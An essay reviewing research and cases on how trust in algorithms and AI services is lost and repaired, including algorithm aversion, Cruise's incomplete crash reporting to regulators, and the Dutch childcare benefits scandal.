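The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) describes a study in which 103 college students rated how 45 imaginary news events would affect their trust in the managers of a local nuclear power plant. Bad news, such as the cover-up of a safety problem, had far more effect than good news. The only good news that had much effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had gained the legal power to shut the plant down.

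The comparison was a little unfair, because a cover-up is dramatic while most of the good news described managers doing what people expect of them. Still, in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that bad news had more effect than good news. In the two surveys behind *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), people's reactions depended on how much they already trusted the industry as well as on whether the news was good or bad.

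Losing trust quickly after a mistake can be sensible. Suppose a patient thinks a program is equally likely to be a good one, which is right 99 times in 100, or a bad one, which is right 90 times in 100. One correct answer should raise her confidence that it is the good one only from 50% to 52%, because both programs are usually right. One mistake should lower it to 9%, because the bad program makes ten times as many. She would then need about 24 correct answers in a row to get back to 50%.

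A mistake should matter much less when even a good forecaster is often wrong. If a good program errs 40 times in 100 and a bad one 50 times, a user who starts out 50% confident that she has the good one should still be 44% confident after one mistake.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

People can overreact to mistakes in difficult tasks like these. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to play admissions officers and use facts from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Before the paid part of the experiment, one group saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model and how wrong each one was. A second group made their own forecasts and saw how wrong those were, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

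People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Across five experiments, those who saw both the model's and humans' forecasts were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. The humans' average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and 90% to 97% larger when they ranked US states by number of airline passengers.

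In the first experiment, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, while those who had seen only the model's forecasts rated it at 2.49. Seeing their own mistakes had no clear effect on people's confidence in themselves. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human still chose the human.

Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because the researchers had described the model as sophisticated and it missed by about 23 percentiles on average. The participants' mistake was to switch to their own forecasts, which were worse. The mistake cost them little, since in the first experiment the model would have earned them an average of $1.78 and their own forecasts $1.38.

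The kind of mistake may matter too. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) describes experiments in which people read too much into an AI's failures on tasks that humans find easy. A chatbot that miscounts the letters in a word looks stupid because a person who did that would probably be bad at harder tasks as well, but an AI's ability to count letters may have little to do with how well it handles harder tasks.

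### When the aversion fades

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who hadn't yet seen the model fail showed no such aversion and were more confident in it than in themselves. This fits Logg and colleagues' finding that people preferred an algorithm's advice.

Experience can also reduce the aversion to algorithms. Filiz and colleagues found in 2021 that people chose an algorithm more often as they made repeated stock forecasts and got feedback on the results. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) describes research by Benedikt Berger and colleagues in which bad advice reduced people's reliance on an algorithm more than on a human, unless the algorithm could learn. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that letting people make small adjustments to an algorithm's forecasts also helps.

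So the original result probably depends on people seeing a fixed algorithm make a few mistakes and then having to commit to it. Patients and benefit claimants seldom get the long run of feedback that might change their minds, and are more likely to hear about one bad failure in the news.

### When one algorithm's failure counts against another

In 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, Longoni and colleagues found that people generalise from an algorithm's failure more than from a person's, an example of spillover. One experiment used the true story of Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care an algorithm cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half of the participants read instead that a person had made the decision. All participants then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to get benefits wrong.

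The table shows average ratings from this experiment and another, where 7 means a mistake is likely.

| What people read | Expect another algorithm to fail | Expect another person to fail |
|---|---|---|
| A failure in disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| A failure in unemployment benefits | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| The same, with a statement that the algorithms (or people) doing this job differ widely | 4.64 | 4.45 |

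Longoni and colleagues attribute the difference to people seeing algorithms as all much the same. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in four experiments but attribute it to people's belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors.

Everyone in the first experiment read about a failure, so some of the gap could come from suspicion of algorithms that people already had. The last row of the table is evidence against this, because a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted after people were told that algorithms differ. The human version of the story may also have seemed odd, since people don't expect one official to miscalculate a whole state's benefits.

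Whether a failure in one AI system should reduce trust in another depends on what the two have in common. American agencies usually build or buy their own systems, so a failure in Arkansas is weak evidence about Kentucky's system. It would be much stronger evidence if the two states shared software, as Waymo's cars largely do.

Spillover could also keep people from claiming money they are entitled to. In one experiment, parents and pregnant people read that Michigan had miscalculated a benefit for poor families. They were less willing to apply for the benefit in their own state if an algorithm had made the mistakes and their state also used one.

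Two things reduced the effect. People who read that an official would make the final decision expected fewer errors than those who read that an algorithm would decide alone (4.30 against 5.39). People also generalised less to other companies when the story attributed the failure to a company rather than an algorithm. A headline saying that "AI" wrongly accused people of fraud may therefore damage trust in other AI systems more than a headline that names the agency responsible.

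### Who gets the blame in a crash?

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people blame automated cars or human drivers more. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, but when both had, they blamed the human more. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations*, found instead that people blamed an automated car more than a human driver who made a comparable mistake, however difficult the situation.

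These results can both be right. When a human and the car shared control, people could blame the human, who was supposed to be paying attention. A driverless car has no driver, so blame falls on the car or the company. If so, driver-assistance systems like Tesla's Autopilot may get too little blame, and driverless taxis may get more than a human driver would.

Blame also differs from moral outrage. Longoni and colleagues cite research in which people were less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was. That could help an agency avoid criticism for a while, even though a person chose the algorithm.

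### What Cruise told its regulators

The robotaxi company Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, lost its permit after one of its cars was involved in a serious crash and the company gave an incomplete account of it. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) approved an expansion of Cruise's driverless service. Less than two months later, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against a red light, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled.

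The Cruise car hit the pedestrian at about 19 miles per hour. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either. But after the car stopped, its software mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Exponent thought an attentive human would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

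Cruise (2024) filed a report with the commission in which the law firm Quinn Emanuel reconstructed what the company had told officials. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the company met officials on October 3, the day after it happened.

| Agency | What it learned from Cruise |
|---|---|
| NHTSA | Connection problems interrupted the video on October 3. Cruise sent a copy that day, but left the dragging out of its written reports one and ten days after the crash. |
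| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Staff played or tried to play the full video on October 3. Nobody mentioned the dragging, and officials left unaware of it. |
| California Public Utilities Commission | A Cruise employee phoned on October 3 and didn't mention the dragging. He says he offered to show the video, which the official disputes. Cruise sent it on October 19. |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | Officials watched the full video on October 3, noticed that the car had moved again and asked about it. |

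Journalists saw only a clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian. Early news reports had wrongly blamed Cruise for the whole accident, and its leaders were so intent on correcting them that they left out the worst thing their car had done, which was to drag her along the road.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership at Cruise and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that anyone meant to mislead them. Cruise and GM were the law firm's clients, and it didn't interview the regulators. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. That is hard to reconcile with an innocent failure to narrate a video, though a company may also accept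 a charge to avoid a trial.

### The crash or the silence?

The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 because the car's behaviour suggested that the company's vehicles couldn't respond safely after hitting a pedestrian. It also cited Cruise's omission, which had made it harder for the department to judge whether the vehicles were safe.

The financial consequences are easier to separate:

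- Cruise paid the California commission $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information, as Claims Journal (2024) reported. It had first offered $75,000.
- It paid NHTSA $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully, according to Chapman (2024), in *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*.
- It paid a $500,000 criminal fine for the false report.
- It paid the injured woman $8 million in a settlement, SFist (2024) reported.

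The three penalties total about $2.1 million, all for what Cruise said or left out. The car's driving led to the settlement and to a recall to correct how Cruise's cars behaved after a collision. Nobody can know whether California would have suspended the permits if Cruise had described the dragging on the first day. The car's behaviour was sufficient grounds for suspension under the state's rules, but if Cruise had been honest, it would have had a software fault to fix without also having a reputation for hiding it.

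OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reported that Cruise had replaced much of its leadership and said it was focused on "earning back public trust". In December 2024, before Cruise could find out whether this would work, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash and the suspension surely made that decision easier, but GM might have made it anyway.

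This evidence is all about regulators' trust. No survey seems to have separated the effect of the crash on the public from the effect of the silence about it. Crashes can probably change public opinion even when nothing is concealed, since Americans' fear of self-driving cars rose after the fatal crashes of 2018.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay far more than they owed. It paid working parents a childcare benefit in advance and checked their claims afterwards. From 2013 it used a program trained on earlier applications to give each claim a risk score, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring claims. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that these officials received no explanation of why a family's claim had scored highly.

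The program counted not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Using nationality this way can also make a false suspicion look true. Suppose two groups of 1,000 families each make mistakes in 10% of their claims, and officials check 300 families in one group and 50 in the other. They will find about 30 mistakes in the first group and 5 in the second. A program that learned from those totals would treat the first group as six times as risky, even though both groups have the same error rate.

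Officials used the score only to choose whom to check, and fraud teams also investigated all the customers of some childcare agencies. The heaviest losses came from how the authority applied the law. A parent who couldn't document a small part of the cost often had to repay the whole year's benefit, so a missing payment of €200 could turn a €10,000 benefit into a €10,000 debt. The authority also judged that many parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused them an ordinary repayment plan.

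Several checks that should have caught this failed. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, and a lawyer inside the tax authority advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Her managers didn't follow the advice.

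A lawyer for some of the parents, a few members of parliament and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws gradually brought the scandal to light. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned the following month. It offered each recognised victim at least €30,000 and cancelled many debts. Working out who had lost more took so long that many families were still waiting years later.

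The scandal's effect is hard to see in national surveys. Trust in the Dutch government rose sharply in early 2020, when the scandal was already in the news, because people rallied behind the government at the start of the pandemic. Trust then fell steeply in 2021 and 2022. The scandal probably contributed, but so did arguments over lockdowns and the longest coalition talks in Dutch history. Voters didn't punish the prime minister, Mark Rutte, whose party came first again in the election two months after the government resigned.

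National averages also miss much of the damage. If 50,000 parents lost all trust in the government, they would make up well under 1% of Dutch adults, too few for most polls to detect. But the loss may affect whether those parents ever claim a benefit again.

### Apologies, denials and promises

What a company should say after a failure depends on what people think went wrong. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed people a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when she was accused of not understanding the rules, but a denial worked better when she was accused of cheating. People seem to forgive one lapse of ability, since capable people sometimes make mistakes, but to treat one dishonest act as a sign of character.

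Denial is still risky for guilty companies. When evidence of guilt came out later, people who had apologised regained more trust than people who had denied it. Cruise's crash was mainly a failure of ability, so an apology might have worked quite well. The company instead left the dragging out of its account, which turned the crash into a question of integrity.

Deception seems to do more lasting damage to trust than bad behaviour alone. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and Lies*, had people play a repeated game in which they could pass money to a partner and hope to get more back. When a partner kept the money, trust recovered after a run of fair behaviour, and a promise to change sped this up. When the partner had also lied, trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and the same run of fair behaviour. The sums were small and the game was short, so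 the study can't show that trust would stay low for years.

In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes. After each one it apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well over time, and denials worked worst. After three mistakes, none of the four had fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or integrity.

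This is how calibrated trust should work, since people have good reason to doubt a robot's third promise after it has broken the first two. Full repair of trust at that point would have been more worrying, because a company could then keep a faulty machine in use by programming it to apologise.

The timing of an apology or promise also matters, at least in emergencies. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) tested a guide robot in a simulated office evacuation with 319 people, after it had guided them badly once. An apology or promise persuaded people to follow the robot again if it came when they were deciding whether to do so, but not if it came straight after the mistake. Following the robot was dangerous if it hadn't improved, so this is evidence of what restores reliance, not of what should restore it.

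### Has any AI service won back the public?

Some services have regained permission to operate. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later, after explaining more clearly how it used personal data, giving people a way to object to the use of their data in training, and adding an age check. The authority had set specific conditions, and outsiders could see whether the company met most of them. But the block concerned privacy law and injured nobody, and people may have returned to ChatGPT only because they found it useful.

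The Dutch government has taken steps that should make another scandal less likely. It opened a public register of government algorithms in 2022, and the Data Protection Authority began coordinating their supervision in 2023. A register lets journalists and lawyers find out that a risk score exists, which most of the parents couldn't do. It doesn't show whether the score is accurate, and it is unlikely to do much to reassure a family that lost its home.

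These steps resemble the one piece of good news that impressed Slovic's students, because each gives outsiders some power to check, though none goes as far as letting citizens shut the system down. Nobody seems to have measured whether patients' trust fell and recovered after the dispute over the Royal Free's patient records, either.

To show that trust has recovered, researchers would need to ask the same question before the failure, soon after it and again after the repair, and also ask it about a similar service that hadn't failed. Researchers can't predict when a failure will happen, but companies that track trust in AI brands every month already collect figures of this kind. Surveying the people the failure hurt would be harder, but it is needed because a brand can recover in a national poll even if none of those people trust it again.
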